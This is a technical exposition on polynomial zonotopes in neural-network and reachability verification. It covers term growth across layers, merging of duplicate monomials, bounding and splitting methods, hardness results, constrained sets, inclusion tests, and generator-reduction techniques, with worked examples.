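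|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 3 | 286 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 | 9 | 92,378 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 | 27 | 348,330,136 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,311,735 | 81 | about 6.4 trillion |

Two cubic layers already produce more monomials than three quadratic ones.

When the degree is much larger than p, the count is close to d^(Lp)/p!, and each extra layer multiplies it by nearly d^p. For ten factors, d^p is 1,024 with quadratic layers and 59,049 with cubic layers. The fourth quadratic layer in the table multiplies the count by only 121, so later layers will multiply it by more.

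With only two input factors, four quadratic layers give 153 monomials and four cubic layers give 3,403. The number of input monomials is therefore manageable when a network controls a system with few state variables. For an image with separate noise on every pixel, a single quadratic layer gives 308,505 monomials.

### Approximation errors add factors

The table counts only monomials of the ten original inputs, but approximating a neuron also adds an error factor. If these factors are dependent, as in Ladner and Althoff's method, later layers multiply them with the input factors and with each other.

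Suppose ten inputs enter a network with 50 neurons per layer, and every neuron uses a quadratic. After the first layer, the set has 65 non-constant monomials in the inputs and 50 error factors. Squaring in the second layer multiplies each error factor by each of those monomials and by every other error factor. Before the second layer adds its own errors, the set has 5,576 monomials, compared with 1,001 if there were no error factors. After the third layer, it has 3,751,933 compared with 43,758, so more than 98 per cent of the monomials contain at least one error factor.

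Making the errors independent does not change the total number of terms in the second layer. The set then has 1,000 dependent generators, 4,575 independent generators and the centre.

### Merging equal monomials

Multiplication often produces the same monomial in several ways. For example, the second layer's output can contain α₁α₂ and α₃α₄, whose product is α₁α₂α₃α₄. Multiplying α₁α₃ by α₂α₄, or α₁α₄ by α₂α₃, gives the same monomial. Storing it three times wastes memory, and the next layer would then multiply each copy by every other term.

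The compact operation merges these duplicates. To find them, it sorts the columns of the exponent matrix lexicographically, by first exponent, then by second exponent where the first are equal, and so on. This puts equal columns next to each other.

For ten input factors and no error terms, merging after every quadratic layer has this effect:

| Layer | Generators before merging | Generators after merging |
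|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,210 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 501,500 | 43,757 |
| 4 | 957,403,160 | 5,311,734 |

The final column is one less than the number of monomials because the centre is not a generator. Without merging, the number of generators would roughly square and then halve at every layer, so the fourth layer would create about 3 trillion.

Merging cannot reduce the number of terms below the number of distinct monomials, so it does not stop the growth in the last column. It also requires sorting the h columns, which takes on the order of h log h comparisons. Each comparison may involve all p exponents, so the total work is O(p · h · log h), where O(…) gives the growth rate without constant factors.

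### Evaluating polynomials of higher degree

An approximating polynomial of degree o contains the powers x, x², …, x^o. The simplest way to evaluate it is to multiply the set by itself repeatedly, scale each power by its coefficient, add everything up and merge at the end. Ladner and Althoff show with a small example how many duplicates this creates. Let

x = 1 + α + 2α²

and evaluate x + x². The first power has two generators. Multiplying out the second power term by term gives eight more, with the exponents 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Merging reduces the ten generators to four:

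x + x² = 2 + 3α + 7α² + 4α³ + 4α⁴

For a set with h generators, the same procedure creates (h + 1)^i − 1 generators for the i-th power. Summing over all powers up to o gives

((h + 1)^(o+1) − 1)/h − (o + 1)

For a quadratic, this simplifies to h(h + 3), twice the number in the formula of Kochdumper and colleagues. The difference arises because the simple procedure stores the product of terms 1 and 2 separately from the product of terms 2 and 1. Higher degrees produce more repetitions, since a product of o different terms appears once for each of the o! orders in which they can be multiplied.

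If a polynomial zonotope has 100 generators, each with its own factor, applying a cubic polynomial creates 1,040,600 generators for 176,850 different monomials. A polynomial of degree 5 creates 10.6 billion generators for about 97 million different monomials.

Merging takes more work than the multiplications. Sorting on the order of h^o columns costs p · h^o · log(h^o), so the evaluation as a whole costs

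O(o · p · h^o · log h)

Ladner and Althoff reduce this by keeping the columns sorted throughout the calculation. Their method relies on the fact that adding the same column to two exponent columns does not change their lexicographic order. Multiplying a sorted list of monomials by a single monomial therefore gives another sorted list.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the columns of the original set once.
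2. To form the next power, multiply the previous power by the centre and by each of the h terms of the original set, and multiply the original set by the previous power's centre. This gives h + 2 sorted lists.
3. Combine the lists by repeatedly taking the smallest column among their first remaining entries. If it equals the column taken just before, add the two generators. Otherwise, start a new column.
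4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the power o.
5. Multiply each power by its coefficient in the polynomial, and combine the o sorted results in the same way.

In the example, the original exponents are 1 and 2. Step 2 gives the lists (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). Step 3 takes the exponents in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, so equal exponents are next to each other without another sort.

A heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest entry, holds the first remaining column of each list. Finding the next column among h + 2 lists then takes about log h comparisons instead of the log(h^o) that a full sort needs. The total cost becomes

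O(p · h^o · (log h + log o))

Compared with the simple procedure, this saves a factor that approaches o when h is much larger than o. If the hidden constants are equal, the factor for 1,000 generators is about 1.8 for a quadratic and about 4.1 for degree 5. The h^o term remains because the algorithm still forms all the products.

Ladner and Althoff report a speed-up of up to a thousand times for their complete refinement method, but they do not time the sorted evaluation separately. Their polynomials had degree at most 5, so based on the complexity formulas, sorting would account for at most a factor of about five.

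### Memory

For a layer of n neurons, the dependent generators form an n × h matrix, the exponents form a p × h matrix, and the independent generators form an n × q matrix. Storing the set therefore takes n(h + q) real numbers and ph whole numbers, plus the centre.

Ladner and Althoff's digit classifier has 784 input pixels and 200 neurons per hidden layer. At eight bytes per number, a million generators, the most they allowed, would take 1.6 gigabytes in a hidden layer. If each pixel has its own factor, the exponents take another 0.8 gigabytes at one byte each. Each hidden layer can add 200 error factors, each with its own row in the exponent matrix. After five layers, if no factors have dropped out, the matrix has 1,784 rows and takes more memory than the generators. A monomial of degree 4 involves at most four factors, so nearly all the entries are zeros, and storing only the non-zero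 exponents would take much less memory.

Memory use peaks before merging. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the fourth quadratic layer creates 957 million columns, and merging reduces these to 5.3 million. Even for a single neuron, the temporary columns take about 7.7 gigabytes for coefficients and 9.6 gigabytes for exponents. The sorted evaluation doesn't avoid this peak, because the published algorithm forms all the products of a power before combining them.

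The exponents also grow. Eight quadratic layers can produce an exponent of 256, which no longer fits in one byte. In calculations over time, every time step can double the degree, so one second in steps of 0.005 seconds, or 200 steps, could in principle produce a degree of 2²⁰⁰. Kochdumper and Althoff observe that generators with large exponents are usually small, so order reduction, which removes the smallest generators first, removes them without a direct limit on the exponents.

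### What "polynomial complexity" assumes

Kochdumper and Althoff describe all operations on sparse polynomial zonotopes as having at most polynomial complexity in the dimension n. This seems to conflict with the growth from layer to layer, but their analysis assumes that the numbers of generators and factors stay proportional to n:

h = c_h · n, p = c_p · n, q = c_q · n

where c_h, c_p and c_q are constants. They justify this by limiting the order of the set. The table shows what the assumption does to the main operations, for sets with only dependent generators and for maps with m outputs:

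| Operation | Work in terms of h, p and n | Work if h and p are proportional to n |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a matrix | mnh | mn² |
| Zonotope enclosure | ph + nh | n² |
| Merging | ph log h | n² log n |
| Quadratic map | mn²h + mnh² + ph² log h | mn³ + n³ log n |

(Their own summary table has n log n instead of n³ log n for the quadratic map, but their derivation gives n³ log n.)

If h is proportional to n before a quadratic map, it is proportional to n² afterwards, so the result no longer meets the assumption. Without order reduction, a second quadratic map takes on the order of mn⁵ operations, and a third takes mn⁹. The number of operations is still polynomial in n for any fixed number of layers, but the exponent nearly doubles with each layer.

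Order reduction makes the assumption true again before the next map. Kochdumper and Althoff recommend a maximum order of 50, which means 2,500 generators in 50 dimensions. A quadratic map can turn these into 3,128,750 before merging. To return to 2,500, the reduction step must replace almost all of them with a few generators that enclose their contribution. The limit keeps the running time polynomial but makes the resulting set larger.

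With a limit on the order, measured running times grow moderately. Kochdumper and Althoff computed reachable sets for a model of gene regulation with a maximum order of 10. The calculation took 6 seconds in 12 dimensions, 20 seconds in 24, 54 seconds in 36 and 122 seconds in 48. Quadrupling the number of dimensions increased the running time by a factor of about 20, which is between quadratic and cubic growth.

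Two operations in the same paper do not run in polynomial time even under the assumption. Converting a Taylor model can take on the order of n^(4+n) · log n steps, because rescaling the variables expands every power into a sum. Enclosing a set in a polytope can take 2^(n²) steps. Passing a set through a network requires neither operation, so the claim still holds for the operations that a layer uses.

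A limit on the number of generators also restricts the degree. To end a layer with at most a million generators, Ladner and Althoff first reduce the set to at most the o-th root of a million generators, where o is the highest degree in the layer. This allows 1,000 generators before a quadratic layer, 100 before a cubic one and 15 before one of degree 5. In a layer of 200 neurons, 100 generators correspond to an order of 0.5, but their reduction operation requires an order above 1. Such a layer therefore can't use cubics under this rule unless the set already has 100 generators or fewer.

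Xie and Alanwar limit the degree of the stored set instead. Their activation polynomials go up to degree 16, but in most experiments the set keeps only monomials up to degree 2 or 3, and the verifier encloses the rest. A higher-degree approximation can therefore give a weaker proof. They tested this on softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, and measured the largest variation in the scores for which the verifier could still prove the decision. The true limit was 0.750. With stored monomials up to degree 3, quadratic Chebyshev approximations reached 0.654 and degree-4 ones only 0.622, because the quadratics left fewer terms to enclose.

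## Getting bounds and safety answers out of a polynomial zonotope

A polynomial zonotope is a formula, and finding bounds on its values takes a further calculation. A verifier does this calculation at every neuron, to get the interval [l, u] on which it fits a polynomial, and again at the output, to check the specification. Exact bounds are NP-hard to compute in general, so verifiers use bounds that are sound but too wide, and tighten them when a proof fails.

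### Checking a specification

Verifying an aircraft neural network takes up to 300 intervals for its hidden neurons but only a few comparisons between its final scores. A verifier can therefore use a fast method for the intervals and spend more time on the comparisons.

Many specifications require a linear function wᵀy + b of the output to stay positive. Substituting the polynomial zonotope's formula for y gives a single polynomial in the factors, and the specification holds if that polynomial's minimum is positive. Each independent generator lowers the minimum by exactly |wᵀdⱼ|, so only the dependent part is difficult to minimize.

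Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes*, work through the two-dimensional set from the earlier definition, with centre (4, 4) and the monomial α₁³α₂. Suppose a point is unsafe if its coordinates add up to zero or less. The sum of the two coordinates is

8 + 2α₁ + 3α₂ + 4α₁³α₂ + β₁

Its minimum is 2, at α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1 and β₁ = −1, so the set contains no unsafe point.

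For a classifier, the verifier should bound the difference between two scores instead of each score separately. Suppose the scores are 2 + 2α₁ + α₁α₂ and 2α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂. Their ranges, [−1, 5] and [−2.5, 2.5], overlap, but their difference is 2 + 0.5α₁α₂, which is at least 1.5. In Xie and Alanwar's softmax test, the decision held for score variations up to 0.750, but interval arithmetic proved it only up to 0.456. Even straight-line approximations reached 0.576 to 0.614, because the verifier subtracted the probabilities while they still shared factors.

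### Why the exact range is hard to compute

Finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope in one direction requires minimising and maximising a polynomial over a box. This is hard even when every term is a product of two different factors.

Such a polynomial is linear in each factor when the others stay fixed, so moving a factor to at least one of its two ends, −1 or 1, doesn't increase the value. Doing this for each factor in turn leads to a corner of the box, so some corner gives the minimum. But p factors have 2^p corners, and Huang and colleagues prove that finding a corner that gives the minimum is NP-hard.

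Their proof uses a known NP-hard problem about points joined by lines. The task is to delete as few lines as possible so that the points fall into two groups, with no line inside either group. To turn this into a polynomial, give each point a factor and each line the term 0.5αᵢαⱼ, where i and j are the points it joins. A corner of the box then assigns every point to the group −1 or the group 1. A line inside a group contributes 0.5, and a line between the groups contributes −0.5. If there are L lines and k of them lie inside a group, the polynomial equals

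0.5k − 0.5(L − k) = k − L/2

The smallest possible k is therefore the minimum of the polynomial plus L/2. A fast method for finding this minimum would also solve the problem about points and lines.

For a triangle, the polynomial is 0.5(α₁α₂ + α₁α₃ + α₂α₃). Its minimum is −0.5, which gives k = 1, and deleting one side of a triangle is indeed necessary and sufficient. Bounding each term separately gives −1.5, which would mean k = 0, but the three products cannot all be −1 at once.

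Checking whether a polynomial zonotope touches the region on one side of a plane is therefore NP-hard as well, even at degree two. This is a worst-case result, so a set with few factors may still be easy to check.

### The zonotope enclosure and its intervals

The fastest way to get bounds is the zonotope enclosure, which replaces each monomial with a new independent factor β, or with 0.5 + 0.5β if all its exponents are even.

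Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate this with the set

(−0.5, −0.5) + α₁(1, 1) + α₂(0, 1) + α₁α₂(−1, 1) + α₁²(1, 1)

The squared term moves the centre to (0, 0) and leaves the generator (0.5, 0.5). The other three generators are unchanged. Adding the absolute values of the generators in each coordinate gives the box [−2.5, 2.5] × [−3.5, 3.5]. If the square were treated as ranging over [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], the lower bounds would be −3.5 and −4.5.

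The same sum works in any direction d, after multiplying each generator by dᵀ. The largest value of dᵀx over a set is its support function in direction d, and an upper bound on it confines the set to one side of a plane. Bounds in several directions confine the set to a polytope, which is a box if the directions are the coordinate axes. Kochdumper and Althoff leave open how to bound the dependent part after projecting the set onto d, but they name interval arithmetic, Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation as options.

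No fixed factor limits how much too large a zonotope enclosure can be. Huang and colleagues show this with Chebyshev polynomials, whose values on [−1, 1] always stay between −1 and 1:

- 4α³ − 3α has a zonotope enclosure of [−7, 7].
- 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α has a zonotope enclosure of [−41, 41].

The coefficients grow with the degree, but the large terms cancel in the true value. Exponent relaxation can tighten the bounds by lowering the exponents, which introduces a small approximation error.

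### Bernstein bounds

Bernstein bounds account for some of this cancellation. They use the same weights as the Bernstein polynomials described earlier, but here the weighted average equals the polynomial exactly.

Take α − α³, whose exact range is about [−0.385, 0.385]. Term-by-term bounds give [−2, 2]. For Bernstein bounds, first substitute α = 2t − 1, so that t runs from 0 to 1:

α − α³ = −4t + 12t² − 8t³

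The four weights of degree 3 are (1 − t)³, 3t(1 − t)², 3t²(1 − t) and t³. They are never negative and always add up to 1. Each power of t is a combination of these weights, and collecting the terms gives

α − α³ = 0 · (1 − t)³ − (4/3) · 3t(1 − t)² + (4/3) · 3t²(1 − t) + 0 · t³

A weighted average lies within the range of the numbers it averages, so the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest coefficients, −1.333 and 1.333.

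With several factors, each weight is a product of one such weight per factor. The table compares the methods on the two-dimensional set of Kochdumper and Althoff:

| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope enclosure without the saving for squares | [−3.5, 2.5] | [−4.5, 3.5] |
| Zonotope enclosure | [−2.5, 2.5] | [−3.5, 3.5] |
| Bernstein bounds | [−1.5, 2.5] | [−2.5, 3.5] |
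| Exact range | [−1.5, 2.5] | [−1.5, 3.5] |

The coefficients at the corners of the box are values that the polynomial takes, so the bounds are exact if both the smallest and the largest coefficient are at corners, as in the first coordinate here.

The drawback is the number of coefficients, which is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (nₚ + 1) if nₖ is the highest power of factor k, however few monomials the set has. Ten factors that each occur up to the second power give 59,049 coefficients, and 50 factors give at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If a polynomial's exponents are all 0 or 1, its Bernstein coefficients are its values at the corners. The bounds are then exact, but computing every coefficient means evaluating the polynomial at every corner, which is the exponential search from the hardness proof.

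### Splitting the set

Splitting cuts the range of one factor, α, in half and bounds each half separately. The verifier makes two copies of the formula, replacing α with 0.5(1 + s) in one and with −0.5(1 + s) in the other, where s is a new factor between −1 and 1. The first copy covers α from 0 to 1, and the second covers α from −1 to 0.

For α − α³, the first copy is

0.375 + 0.125s − 0.375s² − 0.125s³

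Bounding its terms separately gives [−0.25, 0.625], and by symmetry the second copy gives [−0.625, 0.25]. One split therefore reduces the bounds from ±2 to ±0.625. Further splits bring them closer to the exact ±0.385:

| Pieces | Term by term | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2 | ±1.333 |
| 2 | ±0.625 | ±0.667 |
| 4 | ±0.516 | ±0.417 |
| 8 | ±0.404 | ±0.396 |

The first split improves term-by-term bounds so much because the substitution combines parts of α and α³ into the same terms. But it also expands each power αᵉ into up to e + 1 terms, so the pieces can have more monomials than the original set.

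To check a specification, the standard method combines splitting with the zonotope enclosure:

1. Enclose the set in a zonotope. If the zonotope misses the unsafe region, the set is safe.
2. Otherwise, pick a point in the polynomial zonotope. If the point is unsafe, stop, because the set does intersect the unsafe region.
3. Otherwise, split the set along one factor and repeat the procedure for both pieces.

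In the earlier example, where the coordinates of a safe point must have a positive sum, the first enclosure has a lower bound of 8 − 2 − 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, which does not prove safety. Splitting along α₂ gives a lower bound of 1 for the half with positive α₂, which proves that half safe, but the bound for the other half is still −2. Splitting only this second half along α₁ gives lower bounds of 1.5 and 1.25, which completes the proof with three pieces.

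An unsafe point from step 2 may be one that the model never produces. If some factors still represent the model's inputs, their values at that point give an input to try on the model.

### When splitting fails

Huang and colleagues found that a split can make the enclosure larger. The zonotope enclosure of α² is [0, 1], which is exact. Splitting turns α² into 0.25 + 0.5s + 0.25s² in both copies, whose enclosure is [−0.25, 1], because the value is no longer written as a square. A verifier can avoid this particular loss by keeping the bounds from before the split, which remain valid for each piece. Bernstein bounds never widen after a split, because the coefficients of each piece are averages of the old ones.

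Since the error has no general limit and can grow after a split, it is not obvious that the method ever comes close to the true set. Huang and colleagues prove that it does, on the condition that the verifier keeps returning to every dependent factor. Let r be the number of dependent factors, D the highest degree of any monomial, and ‖G‖ the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the dependent generators. If the verifier splits all pieces along the factors in turn, then after s rounds of splitting the error is at most

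(1 − 2⁻ᴰ)^⌊s/r⌋ · ‖G‖

where ⌊s/r⌋ counts how often the verifier has gone through all the factors. The formula is pessimistic for small cases. For α − α³ it allows an error of 1.75 after one split, while the actual error is 0.24.

Splitting scales badly because the guarantee improves only after all r factors have been split, which produces 2ʳ pieces. Two factors need four pieces, and the five inputs of an aircraft network need 32. With 50 factors, the verifier may need about 10¹⁵ pieces before the guaranteed error falls at all, and for second-degree terms it then falls by only a quarter. Storing approximation errors as dependent generators makes this worse, because each one adds a factor. Splitting only the pieces that still lack a proof, as in the example with three pieces, reduces the number, but it still grows exponentially in the worst case.

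Huang and colleagues began this work after computing the reachable set of a linear system with uncertain, time-varying parameters and trying to plot it in CORA by enclosing and splitting. After more than an hour, the plotted region was still far from the true boundary. The set had about 50 dependent factors, so even 40 successive splits would have left some of them unsplit. Its exponents were all 0 or 1, so the team could find the true boundary points with a form of corner search instead.

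However finely the output set is split, the pieces recover only the polynomial zonotope, not the model's true outputs, because the approximation errors from earlier layers remain. Splitting the input set also shrinks those errors, since each neuron receives a narrower range of inputs, but every piece needs its own pass through the network. Verifiers that aim to decide every case split the input set, individual neurons or both until they find a proof or a counterexample. Kochdumper and colleagues note that such verifiers usually rely on rough interval bounds, which are fast enough to compute for many pieces.

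### Constrained polynomial zonotopes

Some tasks require the intersection itself, for example when a model follows different rules in different regions. The intersection of two polynomial zonotopes need not be a polynomial zonotope. The arc (α₁, α₁²) and the horizontal segment (α₂, 0.25), for instance, meet only at (−0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25). These two separate points cannot form a polynomial zonotope, which is always connected because its factors can vary continuously between any two sets of values.

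Kochdumper and Althoff (2023), in *Constrained polynomial zonotopes*, solve this by adding polynomial equations that the factors must satisfy. The intersection above becomes the set of all points (α₁, α₁²) for which

α₁ − α₂ = 0 and α₁² = 0.25

In general, the intersection keeps the formula of one set and adds equations that make its points equal to points of the other. An extra factor lets us write inequalities as equations too. For example, the points (α₁, α₂) with α₁² + α₂² − 0.5α₃ = 0.5 form a disc of radius 1, because α₃ lets the sum of squares take any value from 0 to 1.

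The equations can even describe the graph of ReLU, which no polynomial zonotope can represent. For inputs x = α₁ in [−1, 1], let the output be y = α₂ and require

α₂² − α₁α₂ = 0, α₂ = 0.5 + 0.5α₃ and α₂ − α₁ = 1 + α₄

The last two equations require y to be at least 0 and at least x, and the first requires it to equal one of them. So y is the larger of 0 and x.

To represent a union, Kochdumper and Althoff introduce two new factors that act as a switch. Their product must be 1, so both are 1 or both are −1. A further equation forces all factors of the second set to zero for one of these values and all factors of the first set to zero for the other. The centre also changes with the value, so each value produces exactly one of the two sets. For two unconstrained sets with ten factors each, the equations have 244 terms before merging.

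One test of these operations used a function that is quadratic on one side of a parabola and linear on the other, with a triangle of two factors and three generators as input. MATLAB computed the exact image in 0.02 seconds, and the result had 12 factors, 13 generators and 8 equations with 85 terms in total. The image consists of curved pieces that a single polynomial zonotope would enclose more loosely.

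Checking whether an exactly represented intersection is empty means finding out whether polynomial equations have a solution with all factors between −1 and 1. This problem is NP-hard because it includes the earlier safety check as a special case. In practice, verifiers again enclose the set in a simpler one. Replacing every monomial in the formula and the equations with a new factor gives a constrained zonotope. Its equations are all linear, so linear programming can check whether it is empty.

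For the two points above, α₁² becomes 0.5 + 0.5β, which the second equation sets to 0.25. α₁ can then take any value from −1 to 1, so the enclosure is the whole segment from (−1, 0.25) to (1, 0.25). Kochdumper and Althoff recommend narrowing the factor ranges first. Here, α₁² = 0.25 restricts α₁ to values between −0.5 and 0.5, which halves the segment. The enclosure still covers the gap between the two points, and only splitting would reveal it. Researchers have since applied constrained polynomial zonotopes to transformers.

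### Checking that one set lies inside another

To prove that a controlled system stays in a safe region forever, it is enough to find a set of safe states and show, with an inclusion test, that all their successors lie in the same set.

One such test for zonotopes tries to express the inner set in terms of the outer one by writing each outer factor as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inner factors. If the absolute values of the constant and weights add up to at most 1 for every outer factor, all the outer factors stay within [−1, 1], so every inner point also belongs to the outer set. Such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the test can fail even when the inclusion holds.

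*Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (Gheorghe, Alanwar and Stoican, 2026) extends this test to sets with monomials and polynomial equations. The method writes each monomial of the outer set in terms of the inner set's monomials, then uses logarithms to turn limits on the monomials into limits on the factors. In six tests with three nested sets, it was correct every time and took 0.6 to 1.3 seconds per test. CORA took 9 to 11 seconds per test and missed all three true inclusions, apparently because it first encloses the sets in larger ones.

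A small example shows that the conditions Gheorghe and colleagues present as sufficient are not. Let the inner set be all values 0.5α and the outer set all values α², with no equations. The conditions hold with a weight of 0.5, since the logarithm of 0.5 is negative. But the inner set is [−0.5, 0.5] and the outer set is [0, 1], so the outer set doesn't contain the inner one. The conditions limit the size of the outer monomial but don't account for the fact that a square can't be negative. A positive result from this test therefore needs a further check before it counts as a proof.

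Inclusion is hard to decide even for ordinary zonotopes, which have no higher-order terms. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that the problem is coNP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study whether the problem is easier when the number of dimensions d is small. They prove that the running time for n generators must grow roughly as n raised to a multiple of d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time. Simply enumerating the corners already takes about this long, so there is little room for improvement.

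Their argument connects zonotopes to small neural networks. Suppose both zonotopes are centred at zero, with generators gᵢ for the inner one and hⱼ for the outer one. The inner zonotope lies inside the outer one if it reaches no further in any direction w, that is, if

f(w) = Σᵢ |wᵀgᵢ| − Σⱼ |wᵀhⱼ|

is never positive. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), the function f is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input w. Testing inclusion therefore means verifying that this network never has a positive output, and Froese and colleagues prove that this is hard for networks of that size.

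Containment is hard to check because it must hold in every direction. If inequalities describe the outer set, each one specifies a single direction, which can be checked with the exact formula for the minimum of a linear function over a zonotope. Linear programming can also decide quickly whether two zonotopes intersect. For polynomial zonotopes, computing the minimum is NP-hard even in a single direction.

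## Keeping the number of terms down

A verifier can limit the number of terms in three ways. Order reduction replaces the shortest generators with a box, exponent relaxation merges terms with similar exponents, and selective refinement raises the degree only in the layers where a higher degree tightens the output most. All three keep the enclosure sound, but each loses different information.

### Order reduction: keep the long generators and box the rest

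Kochdumper and Althoff rank all generators, dependent and independent, by length. To reach order ρ in n dimensions, their reduction keeps the longest ones, about (ρ − 1)n of them, and encloses the rest in a box. The box adds n generators, one for each coordinate, so the target order must be above 1.

Suppose a polynomial zonotope describes two scores of a classifier:

(5, 1) + α₁(2, 2) + α₂(1, −1) + α₁α₂(0.4, 0.4) + α₁³(0.3, 0.3) + α₁²(0.2, 0.2) + β₁(0.1, 0)

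With six generators in two dimensions, the set has order 3. Reducing it to order 2 keeps (2, 2) and (1, −1) and boxes the other four. The reduction first takes the zonotope enclosure of these four terms. The square α₁² becomes 0.5 + 0.5β, so it moves the centre by (0.1, 0.1) and leaves a generator (0.1, 0.1). Adding up the absolute values in each coordinate then gives the box:

(5.1, 1.1) + α₁(2, 2) + α₂(1, −1) + β₂(0.9, 0) + β₃(0, 0.8)

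The reduction leaves the term-by-term bounds on each score unchanged at [1.2, 9.0] and [−2.7, 4.9], but makes the difference between the scores much less certain. Before the reduction, the difference was 4 + 2α₂ + 0.1β₁, which is at least 1.9. Afterwards it is 4 + 2α₂ + 0.9β₂ − 0.8β₃, which can fall to 0.3. The first score is still provably larger, but by a much smaller guaranteed margin.

The reduction loses the dependence between coordinates and the dependence of each monomial on its factors. The terms in α₁α₂, α₁³ and α₁² changed both scores by the same amount, but the box lets each score change separately. Those terms are also no longer tied to the values of α₁ and α₂. If a later layer produces −0.3α₁³ in both coordinates, it should cancel the old α₁³ term but cannot, because that term is now part of β₂ and β₃.

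### Why high-degree terms usually go first

High-degree terms tend to have short generators, so a ranking by length removes them early. Near x = 0, the sigmoid is approximately

0.5 + 0.25x − 0.0208x³ + 0.00208x⁵

If a neuron's input is x = 0.5α, each additional power of x contributes another factor of 0.5. The terms become 0.125α, −0.0026α³ and 0.000065α⁵, and replacing the last one with an interval barely loosens the bound.

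Higher-degree terms can be larger than lower-degree ones when the input interval is wide. For x = 4α, Xie and Alanwar list Taylor terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 with sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60. Reduction by length would box the first-degree term and keep the ninth-degree one. The Taylor polynomial is useless on this interval anyway, because the interval's half-width is 4 and the sigmoid's Taylor series converges only for |x| < π.

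A Chebyshev polynomial is accurate there, but it causes trouble too. Written in powers of α, their degree-10 polynomial is about

0.5 + 1.00α − 1.23α³ + 1.40α⁵ − 0.97α⁷ + 0.29α⁹

These terms largely cancel each other. Boxing just the last two adds 1.26 to each side of the range, more than the full width of the sigmoid's output.

Xie and Alanwar's verifier removes terms by degree rather than by the length of their generators. This protects the first-degree terms, but it also encloses high-degree terms in a box even when their generators are long.

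### Choosing a better box

An axis-aligned box fits slanted generators badly. In the example with two scores, three of the four boxed generators point along the diagonal. A box turned by 45 degrees would have the generators (0.85, 0.85) and (0.05, −0.05), and the lower bound on the difference between the scores would return to 1.9. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary zonotopes by rotating the coordinates before the reduction. Principal component analysis (PCA) can find suitable directions from the generators.

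Absorption lengthens the remaining generators instead of using a box. The generator (0.3, 0.3) is 0.15 times (2, 2), so making (2, 2) 15 per cent longer covers it. Absorbing all four short generators this way leaves only (2.85, 2.85) and (1.05, −1.05), and the lower bound is again 1.9.

In a polynomial zonotope, the longer generator covers the right points, but the factor multiplying it is no longer the α₁ of the original input. Any link between that term and other monomials in α₁ would therefore be false. Absorption suits independent generators, but not dependent ones whose links need to be kept.

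Which method is better depends on the next step of the calculation, as Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, argue for ordinary zonotopes. A set that turns a little at every time step and gets a new box each time grows steadily, even if each box is tight. If the next step multiplies the set by a matrix M, they define the cost of boxing a generator g as

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖ Mg ‖₁

where |·| makes every entry positive and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The formula measures how much wider the bounds after the next step become because of the box. If the next step subtracts the second score from the first, then M = (1, −1). Boxing (0.3, 0.3) costs 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, while absorbing it into (2, 2) costs nothing. RAZeR computes both costs for each surplus generator, absorbs those for which absorption is cheaper and boxes the rest.

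Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear systems at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20. It completed all 44 runs, compared with 43 for boxing along the axes, 18 for boxing along PCA directions and 9 for absorption alone. In 82 per cent of cases it matched or beat the best of four established methods, and it took about 10 per cent longer on average. The benefit was greatest when few generators were allowed. On one system at order 3, the final size measure was 8.63 with RAZeR and 24.8 with boxing along the axes, but at order 20 the values were 3.56 and 3.59. On another system, absorption alone gave an enclosure nearly six times tighter than RAZeR's at order 3.

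*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) selects a reduction method at each step by predicting the error over several future steps, with an unreduced zonotope as the reference. In the RAZeR tests, controllers of this type took 5 to 100 times as long to compute as RAZeR, which matched or beat them on many of the systems.

These 2026 methods are for ordinary zonotopes, but they are relevant to polynomial ones because Kochdumper and Althoff's reduction also ends by reducing an ordinary zonotope, which it builds from the short terms. A better method at that stage can preserve links between coordinates, but the links between monomials have already been lost.

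### Restructuring: making independent generators dependent again

Every box adds independent generators. After many reductions they make up a growing share of the set, and each later quadratic map encloses their products with other terms. Kochdumper and Althoff slow this loss with an operation called restructure. It encloses all independent generators in one box and turns the box's n factors into dependent factors with new identifiers. In the example, β₂ and β₃ become α₃ and α₄:

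(5.1, 1.1) + α₁(2, 2) + α₂(1, −1) + α₃(0.9, 0) + α₄(0, 0.8)

The restructured formula describes the same points as before, but when the next step squares the scores, terms such as α₁α₃ and α₃² now stay in the formula, where later terms can cancel against them. Restructuring prevents the same uncertainty from losing its links again at the next multiplication, but it doesn't recover the links that the reduction broke, so α₃ still has no known relation to α₁³.

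Restructuring usually enlarges the set because it encloses the independent generators in a new box, and it also adds n dependent factors, which create more monomials later. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore restructure only when the independent part is large enough relative to the dependent part. To check this, they enclose each part in its own box and compare the volumes. In the example, the independent box measures 1.8 by 1.6 and the dependent box 6 by 6, so the ratio is 0.08.

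They used a threshold of 0.01 for a two-variable oscillator and 1 for a spacecraft and for the gene regulation model. The 0.01 threshold would trigger the operation in this example. The effect of a given threshold depends on the number of dimensions, because the ratio is the product of the relative widths of all coordinates. If the independent box is half as wide as the dependent one in each of 48 dimensions, the ratio is 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

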